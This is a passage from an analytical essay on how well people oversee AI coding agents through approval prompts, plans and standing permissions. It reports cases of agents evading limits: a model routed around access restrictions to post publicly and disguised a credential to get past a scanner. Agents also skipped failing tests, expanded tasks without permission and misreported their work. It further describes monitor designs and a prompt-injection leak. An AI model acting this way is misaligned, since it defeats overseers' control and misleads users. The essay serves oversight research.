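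*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is a classic study in which students monitored gauges during a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it recommended a wrong action, users took that action about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

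In an approval prompt, the agent has already proposed the command, often with a plausible reason. Students in the gauge task had an independent reading to check the aid against, but a programmer usually has to find independent evidence. Deference could therefore be stronger with agents than it was in the experiment, though the gauge task can't show by how much.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which reports a test of people approving commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt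 showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Sampling error alone would put the true figure between about 12% and 16%. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. (An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.)

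At a 13.6% catch rate, a reviewer who sees 1,000 prompts, five of them dangerous, lets about 4.3 of the five through on average. If the five decisions are independent, there is a 48% chance that the reviewer lets all five through. At the 5% catch rate found late in a session, the reviewer would let 4.75 through on average.

Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its automated check as the default. They may be accurate, but the company chose the test, the comparison and what to report. It gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so readers cannot calculate d′ or c, or tell from the 13.6% whether testers failed to recognize the commands as dangerous or noticed something odd and approved them anyway.

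The setting could have encouraged clicking. The testers had no code, customers or passwords of their own at risk, and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a research environment could do real damage. Research on rare targets suggests that stakes matter. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward diminishes the effect of rarity, and the paper that cites Wolfe's figures found that motivation reduces it. Real users might therefore do better than 13.6%. They might also do worse, because people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and real attackers try to make dangerous commands look harmless.

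The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people at different points. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or how the vendor chose when to make the switch. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop reflects that difference rather than fatigue. A study could separate the two effects by randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt before the session began and counting testers who stopped early.

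### What a 97% approval rate shows

The same Anthropic post reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use of Claude Code, and infers that many click by reflex. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* quotes an earlier company figure of roughly 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

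The approval rate is a poor measure of attention. If five of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them all. A reviewer who approved every harmless prompt and missed 86.4% of the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The two rates differ by less than half a percentage point, even though the second reviewer stops only 13.6% of the dangerous prompts.

Users who approved 97% of prompts turned down 30 in every 1,000. If only five of the 1,000 were dangerous, users refused at least 25 for some other reason, such as an agent heading in the wrong direction. A rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that users had become more careless or that the agent had become better at proposing what they wanted. Users reject whole plans much more often, which suggests that they don't approve everything put in front of them, but plans also give them more to disagree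 with.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. Some of those users may be working in a sealed test environment where this is safe, but others are presumably tired of the prompts.

### Other evidence on approvals

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI tools, commented on the study the day after it appeared. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real". He asked for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about hidden malicious instructions, but not of the tester result.

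Two tests from outside the company give context for the tester result, though neither repeats its design. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people with no software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The other test is the scalex.dev game, which has more than 40,000 runs.

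| Test | Share of actions that were harmful or unrequested | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 (39%) | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | about 34% | about 66% |

People caught a far larger share of bad actions where such actions were common, as the rare-target effect predicts. But the three tests also differ in other ways, so they can't show how much rarity matters. The game warned its players about threats and penalized mistakes. Yan's participants had a plain-language description of each action, and the whole study took them about 11 minutes. Measuring the effect of rarity would require an experiment that changed only the share of dangerous prompts.

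Yan's figures allow a rough calculation of sensitivity and criterion because they include harmless actions. Participants approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so the false-alarm rate was 5.9%. Pooled across participants, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8 and criterion (c) was about 0.7, which means they could tell bad actions from harmless ones fairly well but leaned towards approval. The result also depends on which actions count as bad. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travelers would welcome.

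The game also shows a hint of decline within a session. Players improved over the first few commands, and then their miss rate rose towards the end of the run, whether long or short. But they were also running out of time by then, and may have rushed to get in a few more commands.

Reports from working programmers are consistent with these findings. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The proportion varied by type of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

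Among developers who said they closely review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. Heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more without close review, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were describing their own habits, and the survey did not measure how many harmful actions they let through.

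### Whether long use erodes skill

A tired reviewer can recover overnight, but rest would not repair the slower loss that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi worry about. They argue in their position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI agents wears away the abilities that oversight depends on.

According to this argument, an overseer needs knowledge of the field, the habit of critical judgment, and awareness of what the system is doing at the moment. People keep these abilities by doing the work, so when agents take it over, experienced people get out of practice and newcomers may never learn. A more capable agent also needs help less often, so when it does, the person has had less practice and faces a harder case. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on users'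 approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, agents will learn to produce such plans, which will discourage scrutiny further.

The evidence weakens as the paper's argument proceeds. For loss of practice, one of the more direct studies it cites is Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after Polish clinics introduced an AI aid. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study measured a decline in unaided performance, but it was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the decline. The paper also cites a brain-recording study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity, but that study did not test whether they had become worse at catching errors.

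Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on agents specifically comes from developers' own reports of losing touch with their code, and from research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Developers could take such shortcuts because they have lost skill, but also because they lack time. The feedback loop through training is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as potential. The 1,053-tester study measured changes within a single session, so it isn't evidence about skill loss.

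Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that users only evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorize an agent's actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for users to keep up. Adaptation may therefore be harder, but it could still succeed. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have adapted by stepping in when something looks wrong instead of judging each command. The records do not show whether they step in at the right moments.

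The paper proposes remedies for both fatigue and loss of skill. Enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks are meant to keep reviewers alert, and regular work without AI is meant to preserve their expertise. Training would teach them which errors to expect and how to notice when their attention is slipping. The paper also proposes that employers drop output targets that reward fast approval. Finally, it suggests deliberately adding steps to the review, such as having reviewers record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question like "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before a risky action.

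Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies on people who approve agent actions, and related experiments give mixed results. Forced delays did not improve detection of rare targets in Wolfe's experiments, although Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which delays reduced the shift in criterion. A question that makes the reviewer think may work better than a pause, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that curb overreliance. Pauses and questions also slow the review. If a question adds 15 seconds to a 30-second review, a person can judge 80 actions an hour instead of 120.

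## Whether one action can be judged on its own

Rest, time and better incentives would ease many of the problems reviewers have with long runs of prompts, but they can't supply facts that a prompt leaves out. Even if the programmer with the billing agent is alert, knows the software well and has a whole afternoon to consider one command, they may be unable to tell whether it is safe. An equally careful colleague may also have a different idea of what "safe" means.

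### Commands with hidden effects

To fix the tests, the billing agent may need to run an installation script. The programmer then sees a request to run "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. Approving the command means approving all of them, including any that download and run other code.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found this example among 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were fault reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated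 harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information about what the command would do. The 80 cases provide little evidence about what an attentive reviewer could have learned, since nobody was judging the actions one at a time. The 31 are better evidence, but they don't show how often prompts mislead people, because users rarely report an obscure command that did no harm.

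The wording of a command is a poor guide to its effect because many different commands can delete a file, and one command can do different things depending on its settings and surroundings. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde (~), which is also shorthand for the user's home directory. The agent hadn't marked the tilde as an ordinary character, so it deleted the home directory instead. An expert could have spotted that mistake in the text of the command, but not the danger in another example from Zhong and colleagues, "cargo build", a standard command for compiling a program. If an attacker has tampered with one of the packages the program uses, the build can read the user's login key and alter the computer's settings, even though the command is identical to one that starts a harmless build.

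A reviewer could read setup.py and whatever it calls. That might take a few minutes for a short script, but a large program can use hundreds of packages. The reviewer can't rely on asking the agent what happened instead, because in the incident and attack reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A preview of the file changes would help more than a closer reading of the command.

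### The same action in different settings

The command "git push origin main" uploads code to an online repository nicknamed "origin". Developers run it many times a day. Uploading a company's billing code this way is routine if the repository is private, but if it is public, the command publishes the code and any passwords left in it. A programmer can't tell from the nickname which kind of repository it is.

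OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which a post was wrong because of its destination. The company had told an internal model, which could work alone for very long periods, to post its results from a public machine-learning benchmark only to Slack, an office chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, which would have been correct for any other participant. The model spent an hour finding a way around the limits on its outside access and then posted its results publicly on GitHub.

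*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a checker misses when it sees only the action. It contains 100 pairs of workflows for office agents. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but the earlier steps make it a breach of company policy in one and acceptable in the other. In one pair, the agent sends an order notification either to the customer's verified contact or to somebody else. In another, it publishes a product update with or without the required approval.

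A language model given only the policy and the final action flagged 9% of the violations. When it was also given the earlier steps and the related records, it flagged 96% of them and cleared 94% of the harmless counterparts.

Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the 9% is low partly because they wrote the cases so that the final action would look harmless. When they ran the comparison on records from a real company's marketing agent, the additional information raised detection by 49 percentage points instead of 87. This is still a large difference, but it comes from one company.

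A list of earlier steps may not be enough either. One of the filters tested could read the steps but did not work out facts such as whether an approval existed, and it missed 92% of the violations that depended on such facts. A programmer with 200 earlier commands on the screen could have the same trouble.

Missing context is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome in judging a single action, since a programmer who thinks to check can look up whether a repository is public. Developers say they take the setting into account. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 82% were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 67% were less willing if the request didn't fit the task. These answers are self-reported,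 and a third of the respondents admitted that they skim the requests.

### Permitted steps and forbidden totals

Sometimes a reviewer could not point to any single step that caused the harm. For example, an agent that pays suppliers might be allowed to make any payment of up to $500 without special permission, while its department has $2,000 to spend this month.

| Payment | Amount | Within the $500 limit | Total so far |
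|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | Yes | $450 |
| 2 | $450 | Yes | $900 |
| 3 | $450 | Yes | $1,350 |
| 4 | $450 | Yes | $1,800 |
| 5 | $450 | Yes | $2,250 |

Every payment is within the limit, but together they exceed the budget by $250. A lower limit would only delay the problem. Let f be any rule that looks at the amount x of the current payment, and at nothing else, and then allows or denies it. If f allows some amount x above zero, it will allow that amount every time, because it takes no account of earlier payments. After n payments the total is nx, which exceeds the budget B as soon as

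n > B/x

If the agent can keep making payments, a rule that judges each payment on its own can guarantee that the total stays within budget only by denying every payment. A person who sees only the current request has the same problem, because they have no grounds for answering two identical requests differently. The company could allow at most 100 payments of $20 each, which would keep the total within $2,000. But that would block a $450 invoice that the budget could easily cover, and someone would have to count the payments, so the rule would no longer judge each payment on its own.

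The solution is to keep track of the total so far, S, and allow a payment only if

S + x ≤ B

A program can maintain that number and enforce it as a spending cap, but other combinations are harder to track. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable.

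Hossain and colleagues call a violation *local* if the proposed action is enough to reveal it, and *cumulative* if a reviewer has to relate the action to earlier events. To detect cumulative violations, their automated monitor updates a record S after each event e:

Sₜ = F(Sₜ₋₁, eₜ)

For the budget, F is addition. For the invoices, F has to record which sources went into each file, so that report.csv still counts as containing raw invoice data after the agent copies or renames it. The monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with this record and 16 of 80 without it. However, someone has to decide in advance what to record. A budget needs one number, but a record for data leaks has to cover files, recipients and permissions, and it will miss any route its designers didn't foresee.

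The paper also reports a test in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the approval screen. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests, and those who saw its exact details approved 43%. Those who also saw the user's original instruction and the history of earlier steps approved 33% or 24%, depending on the layout.

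People received the history and the instruction together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Even with both, they approved at least a quarter of the cumulative violations. They took a median of 33 to 39 seconds per decision, compared with 16 seconds for the short description. A reviewer who needs the history for every action would review about half as many actions in the same time.

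### Monitoring a sequence

An agent may also try to evade a check on single actions. In another incident that OpenAI describes, its long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner. Someone who saw only one of the later steps, without that comment, might have found nothing wrong with it.

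OpenAI paused internal use of the model after such incidents. In July 2026 it reported that it had restored limited access with changes that included new tests based on the incidents, further training, and an automated monitor. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a limit, and it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews the flagged actions with a specific suspicion to investigate, and lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

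To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all low severity. The company's own assessment includes neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate.

One of the misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. Anyone who knows the command can recognize the danger from its text alone. A monitor for sequences may therefore overlook an action that a simple check on single commands would have stopped, so a system could reasonably use both.

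### Disagreement about risk

Even when reviewers know everything relevant about an action, they may disagree about whether to allow it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three raters label 125 actions by coding agents as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

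P is the proportion of pairs of ratings that match, and Pₑ is the proportion that would match if the raters assigned the labels at random, using each label as often as they did overall. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The result was 0.52, which would mean actual agreement of about 71% if, for example, chance alone produced 40%.

However, the raters were three language-model personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, so some of the disagreement was built in. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Turan had also deliberately chosen many borderline actions. The 0.52 shows that attitudes to risk can change the labels a great deal, but it doesn't measure how much human reviewers differ.

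In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer-science students whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse in each of 156 situations. In one, the user has asked the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes to move a small image to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days. In a matching situation, the agent proposes to delete the image permanently.

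The students agreed unanimously on 79 of the 156 situations, split two to one on 70, and each gave a different answer on the remaining seven. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.54 for whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 for all four responses. The students were divided even about actions that nobody had requested. In 12 pairs of situations, the agent proposed the same action, but the user had requested it in only one of the two. In one pair, the agent proposed to move a meeting after the user had asked it either to do so or only to look for conflicts in the calendar. Across the pairs, the students voted to act 81% of the time when the user had requested the action and 53% of the time when the user had not.

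Agreement was even lower in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), where three annotators used the same written criteria to decide when to intervene in a series of 56 agent actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, but no action was flagged by all three. Two annotators agreed with each other less often than chance would predict. With so few flags, a few different answers would change these figures considerably.

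People have agreed much more closely in other studies. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), all three annotators agreed on 70 of 84 labels for the safety of an action. They could see the scenario and full definitions throughout, but *AURA-Eval* also dropped scenarios that turned out to be ambiguous. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people agreed on 210 of 216 cases. They judged entire sequences of actions, each against a safety criterion written for that case.

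The studies differ too much to compare directly, but a specific criterion and a full account of the situation probably help. General criteria alone were not enough for the people deciding when to intervene.

People also agree more easily on what an action is than on whether to allow it. Yan's study of permission policies, the source of the airport call, also had three people classify 120 tools by what they do, what data they handle and whom they affect. Their agreement was close to 0.9 on the same kind of scale. They read the tools' descriptions but never ran the tools, so they could have agreed on the wrong classification if a description was false.

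More information can settle a disagreement about what a command will do, but not one about how much risk to accept. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 23% of developers said they would never let an agent delete files, while 69% said they were less likely to allow deletions than other requests. If both kinds of developer review requests for the same company and the company has no rule on deletions, whether a deletion is approved depends on who is on duty.

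### Actions a person can judge singly

A reviewer can judge an action on its own if the request shows the action's effects, earlier steps don't matter, and a clear rule applies. For example, a user can refuse a request to read the file that holds their login key without knowing what the agent did before, because the file's location shows what is at stake. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that asks about access to such a file whichever command the agent uses, so the question is about the effect. Requests for administrator rights can be equally simple to judge, and 56% of the developers whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they would never grant them.

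An action considered on its own is often easier to refuse than to establish as safe. A $5,000 payment breaks a $500 limit whatever came before it, but whether a $450 payment fits the budget depends on earlier spending. In the survey, 98% of developers were more comfortable with requests that only read data, but reading a customer list can be the first step in leaking it.

People can miss even violations that are visible in the request. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the history on screen approved 18% to 25% of these local violations and 28% to 36% of the cumulative ones. The groups were small, and reviewers who rarely see a violation may do worse.

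In the billing example, the programmer can judge a request to list a project folder from the prompt alone. Installing a library or running the tests executes code that the prompt doesn't show, so the programmer needs more information or needs to review something larger than a single command, such as a plan or a batch. The programmer would also have to open the temporary folder before approving its deletion, to see whether it holds the only copy of last month's invoices, even though the command looks as simple as listing a folder.

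## Approving plans, standing permissions, batches and samples

If the billing agent issues 400 commands and the programmer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes three hours and twenty minutes. A ten-step plan for the same repair takes a few minutes to read. Every kind of bundle saves time by letting one decision cover actions the reviewer doesn't look at.

| Bundle | What the reviewer sees | What the decision authorizes | What can escape |
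|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Intended steps, in words | Whatever the agent does to carry them out | Departures from the plan, and bad ways of following it |
| Standing permission | One command, or a pattern | Every later command that fits the pattern | Harmful commands with the same wording |
| Batch | A list or summary of specific items | All of the items | An item that differs from the others |
| Sample | Some of the actions | Acceptance of the rest | Harmful actions outside the sample, or in it but unrecognized |

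### Plans

An agent writes a plan of what it intends to do before it chooses the commands. One step of the billing agent's plan might be to remove temporary data from failed tests. By approving that step, the programmer authorizes any deletion the agent later thinks the step requires.

Plans seem to prevent some bad actions from arising. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four oversight strategies by having 48 people supervise agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping it by as much. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when a risky moment seemed to need their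 judgment, and that having the controls was not enough.

So a plan may mainly help the programmer steer the agent. The programmer can say "leave that folder alone" before the agent starts, but the plan does little to help them notice the deletion an hour later. The study was small, and none of the four strategies came out best on every measure of participants' opinions.

Even before the agent starts, people may not know which parts of a plan to change. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a repair and planning a trip. Three tasks came with a flawed plan and three with a perfect one. Some participants could edit the plan, while others had to accept it as written. Separately, some checked each action as the assistant carried out the plan, and others let it run. The researchers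 rated every plan from 1 to 5.

Editing lowered the average rating slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7. All three perfect plans got worse on average, and only one of the flawed plans got better. That plan put two currency trades into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. Without edits, the task failed every time. When people could edit the plan, the task succeeded for 10% to 13% of them.

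Participants who had to take the plans as written could barely tell good plans from bad ones. Averaged over the tasks, about 87% trusted the perfect plans and about 87% trusted the flawed ones, which put their signal-detection sensitivity close to zero. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because one of the flawed plans still led to the right result 78% of the time when the assistant ran it alone. But they also trusted the currency plan, which never worked, between 80% and 89% of the time.

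A plan with the top rating could also lead to a bad result. The assistant had such a plan for a trip to Japan, but it usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. It got the trip right 6% of the time when nobody edited the plan or checked the steps, and 22% or 23% of the time when people checked each step. Checking single actions therefore caught some errors that people could not have found by reading the plan, though most people still missed them.

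The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a very weak model by current standards, and the participants had only a small bonus at stake. Newer agents write better plans, so users have fewer mistakes to correct, and more of their edits will be to plans that had nothing wrong with them.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may well be true, because plans are written in ordinary language and concern choices that users care about.

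However, a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose it has k steps, and the user would object to each one 3% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they object to at least one is

1 − 0.97ᵏ

For a 16-step plan, this is 39%. Users could therefore reject plans at the reported rate without giving each step any more thought than they give a prompt.

Rejecting a plan can also be a way of asking for a better draft. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. These developers often discussed a plan with the agent over several rounds, for example asking why it needed two classes or telling it which of several approaches to take. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful than other users or have harder tasks.

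The 39% therefore shows that users engage with plans, but not whether they catch dangerous ones. A company could measure this by inserting a harmful step into some plans, much as Anthropic's research vendor inserted a dangerous command into permission prompts.

### When the agent departs from the plan

Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used the plan as evidence of what the agent had done. They assumed the agent had followed the plan, so if the plan looked sound, they saw less need to read the code. One explained, "I just look at the plan", and said he didn't care what the agent did in between. Some had put a lot of work into the plan, even writing the most important piece of code themselves and giving it to the agent as an example to follow.

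The interviews show that this habit exists among experienced users, but not how common it is. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also tended to give agents small tasks, where a departure from the plan can do less damage.

In most coding agents, nothing forces the model to follow its plan. At each step the model chooses an action from everything it has in front of it, including error messages and the contents of files, and the plan may lose influence as this material piles up. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely agents follow a plan in 21,120 runs of a bug-fixing agent, using four language models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. The researchers scored each run as

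PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and POC is the share that it carried out in the right order. PPF falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, changes it and submits the result without any testing scores 0.5 on PPC and POC and 1 on PPF, which gives an overall score of 0.63. An agent can therefore get a moderate compliance score after skipping every step that would show whether the repair works.

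The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added phases but often omitted or reordered planned ones. Devstral-small carried out the planned phases in order but added extra ones. Compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations.

These plans came from the agent's standard instructions, so the agent might follow a plan more closely if a user had just discussed and approved it. An agent may also be right to depart from a plan, for example if it discovers that the bug is somewhere else. But the agents generally fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without it.

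Users do notice such departures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They found 6,623, and in 11.5% of them the agent had departed from an expected or agreed course. This is a share of complaints, so it can't show how often agents abandon their plans. People don't usually post when an agent follows its plan, and they can't post about departures they didn't notice.

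Several developers in the interviews also treated passing tests as proof that the finished code was correct. Tests give evidence that a plan can't, because they run the actual code, but an agent may be able to change the tests. One user in the Reddit collection asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. If the billing agent did the same, the software would still be broken even though the programmer had approved the plan and the test report showed no failures.

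### Standing permissions

Many coding agents offer a third answer besides "allow" and "deny", usually worded "always allow" or "don't ask again". It creates an *allow-rule*, a pattern that the agent's software compares with later commands. Commands that match the pattern run without a prompt.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how one of them, OpenCode, forms the pattern for a standing permission. Its dictionary of about 130 entries lists how many words identify each kind of command. The number is two for git, a program that records versions of code. A user who chooses "always allow" for one commit, or saved version, therefore creates the rule "git commit *", in which the asterisk stands for anything.

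This rule is much narrower than one that allows every git command. It wouldn't cover "git push", for instance, which can publish the company's code. But the user has authorized an unlimited number of other commands after looking at only one. A newer version of OpenCode's permission system also saves approvals in a database, so they can outlast the task that prompted them.

What a permitted command does can change after the user creates the rule allowing it. In many JavaScript projects, "npm run test" starts the program listed under "test" in the project's settings file. If the agent edits that file, the same command may start a different program, and the old rule still allows it.

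Some rules exclude almost nothing. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. It says "5% allow any shell command outright" and another 43% have rules such as "python:*", which allows any command that starts the Python programming language. Anthropic regards such rules as practically equivalent to allowing everything, because an agent can write a Python program to delete files or send them elsewhere.

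The company doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who writes a rule writes one that removes most of the protection. If they are shares of users with rules, about a quarter of all active users have such a rule. Either way, very broad permissions are common. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

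The safety a user gives up by creating an allow-rule depends on how well they were reviewing commands before. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. If real users do no better at that point, an allow-rule lowers their catch rate for the commands it covers from about 5% to zero, which is a small loss. But the same rule removes a real safeguard if the user had been reading each Python command carefully.

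A narrow rule can improve review. If the programmer always allows commands that only list the contents of folders, fewer prompts remain and each can get more attention. But when the prompt appears, the programmer is usually thinking about the command on the screen. To decide on a rule, they would have to consider whether every command that fits the pattern would be acceptable, including any that an attacker might plant.

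In Claude Code's automatic mode, a program checks the agent's actions. The mode suspends allow-rules as broad as "python:*" because they would let commands skip the check. Narrower allow-rules still take effect before the check. The broad rules remain in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

A user may also accept rules that someone else wrote. Software projects often include a settings file with allow-rules for everyone who works on them. In the design described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), these rules have no effect until the user marks the project's folder as trusted, so opening a stranger's project doesn't automatically grant it permissions. But one click on "trust" activates all of the project's allow-rules, whether or not the user has read them. The design also checks prohibitions first and gives them priority, so an old "always allow"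 can't override a newer ban.

### Supervising the terms of delegation

Plans and standing permissions both set terms for the agent's work, and a person could focus on reviewing changes to those terms. In October 2026, Mittal and colleagues proposed a shift toward this kind of supervision. Users would say beforehand how they expect the agent to carry out the task, perhaps using a trial run that shows the whole process without real effects. During the work, the interface would group actions by goal and alert the user when the arrangement changed.

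The billing agent might run 400 commands within its original terms and ask to change those terms five times, for example to alter a second program or to continue beyond the agreed hour. The programmer could spend ten minutes on each change and finish within an hour. One of the 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed already works in a similar way. This user limits the time and the number of attempts, and requires the agent to ask before it expands the task.

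The proposal addresses a weakness in relying on people to notice trouble. Across the 23 kinds of failure in the survey, those that users rated as more severe tended to be those they thought harder to notice. But Mittal and colleagues did not build or test the interface they propose, and it would face some difficulties.

Something has to detect that the terms have changed. An agent that decides for itself when to ask will carry on without asking if it misjudges its limits. In 7.5% of the failures the researchers found on Reddit, the agent extended the task without permission, and in another 4.2% it took a consequential step without checking first. Agents also sometimes misreport what they have done. A separate program would therefore need to compare the agent's actions with the terms, which is easy when the terms are a list of permitted folders and much harder when they are an instruction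 to "keep the changes small".

Writing down an agent's permissions doesn't enforce them, either. Many projects contain a file of instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested whether such a file keeps agents within set boundaries, and found that it worked only as advice, which different agents interpreted differently. An enforced gate can stop requests, but only those on its list. The study's evidence has gaps, because a setup mistake left the gate switched on in some runs meant to test the file alone.

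Users rely heavily on instructions. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a failure most often said they would change their instructions to prevent another. Changing the agent's permissions was more popular among people who had only imagined the failure.

Finally, an agent can do harm without changing the terms. For example, compiling the billing software with a tampered package stays within the agreed goal, folder and time, so the programmer would need another protection against it.

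### Batches

A batch consists of actions or cases that already exist in full, so the reviewer could examine any of them. Approving them together makes sense when they are alike in every way that matters to the decision.

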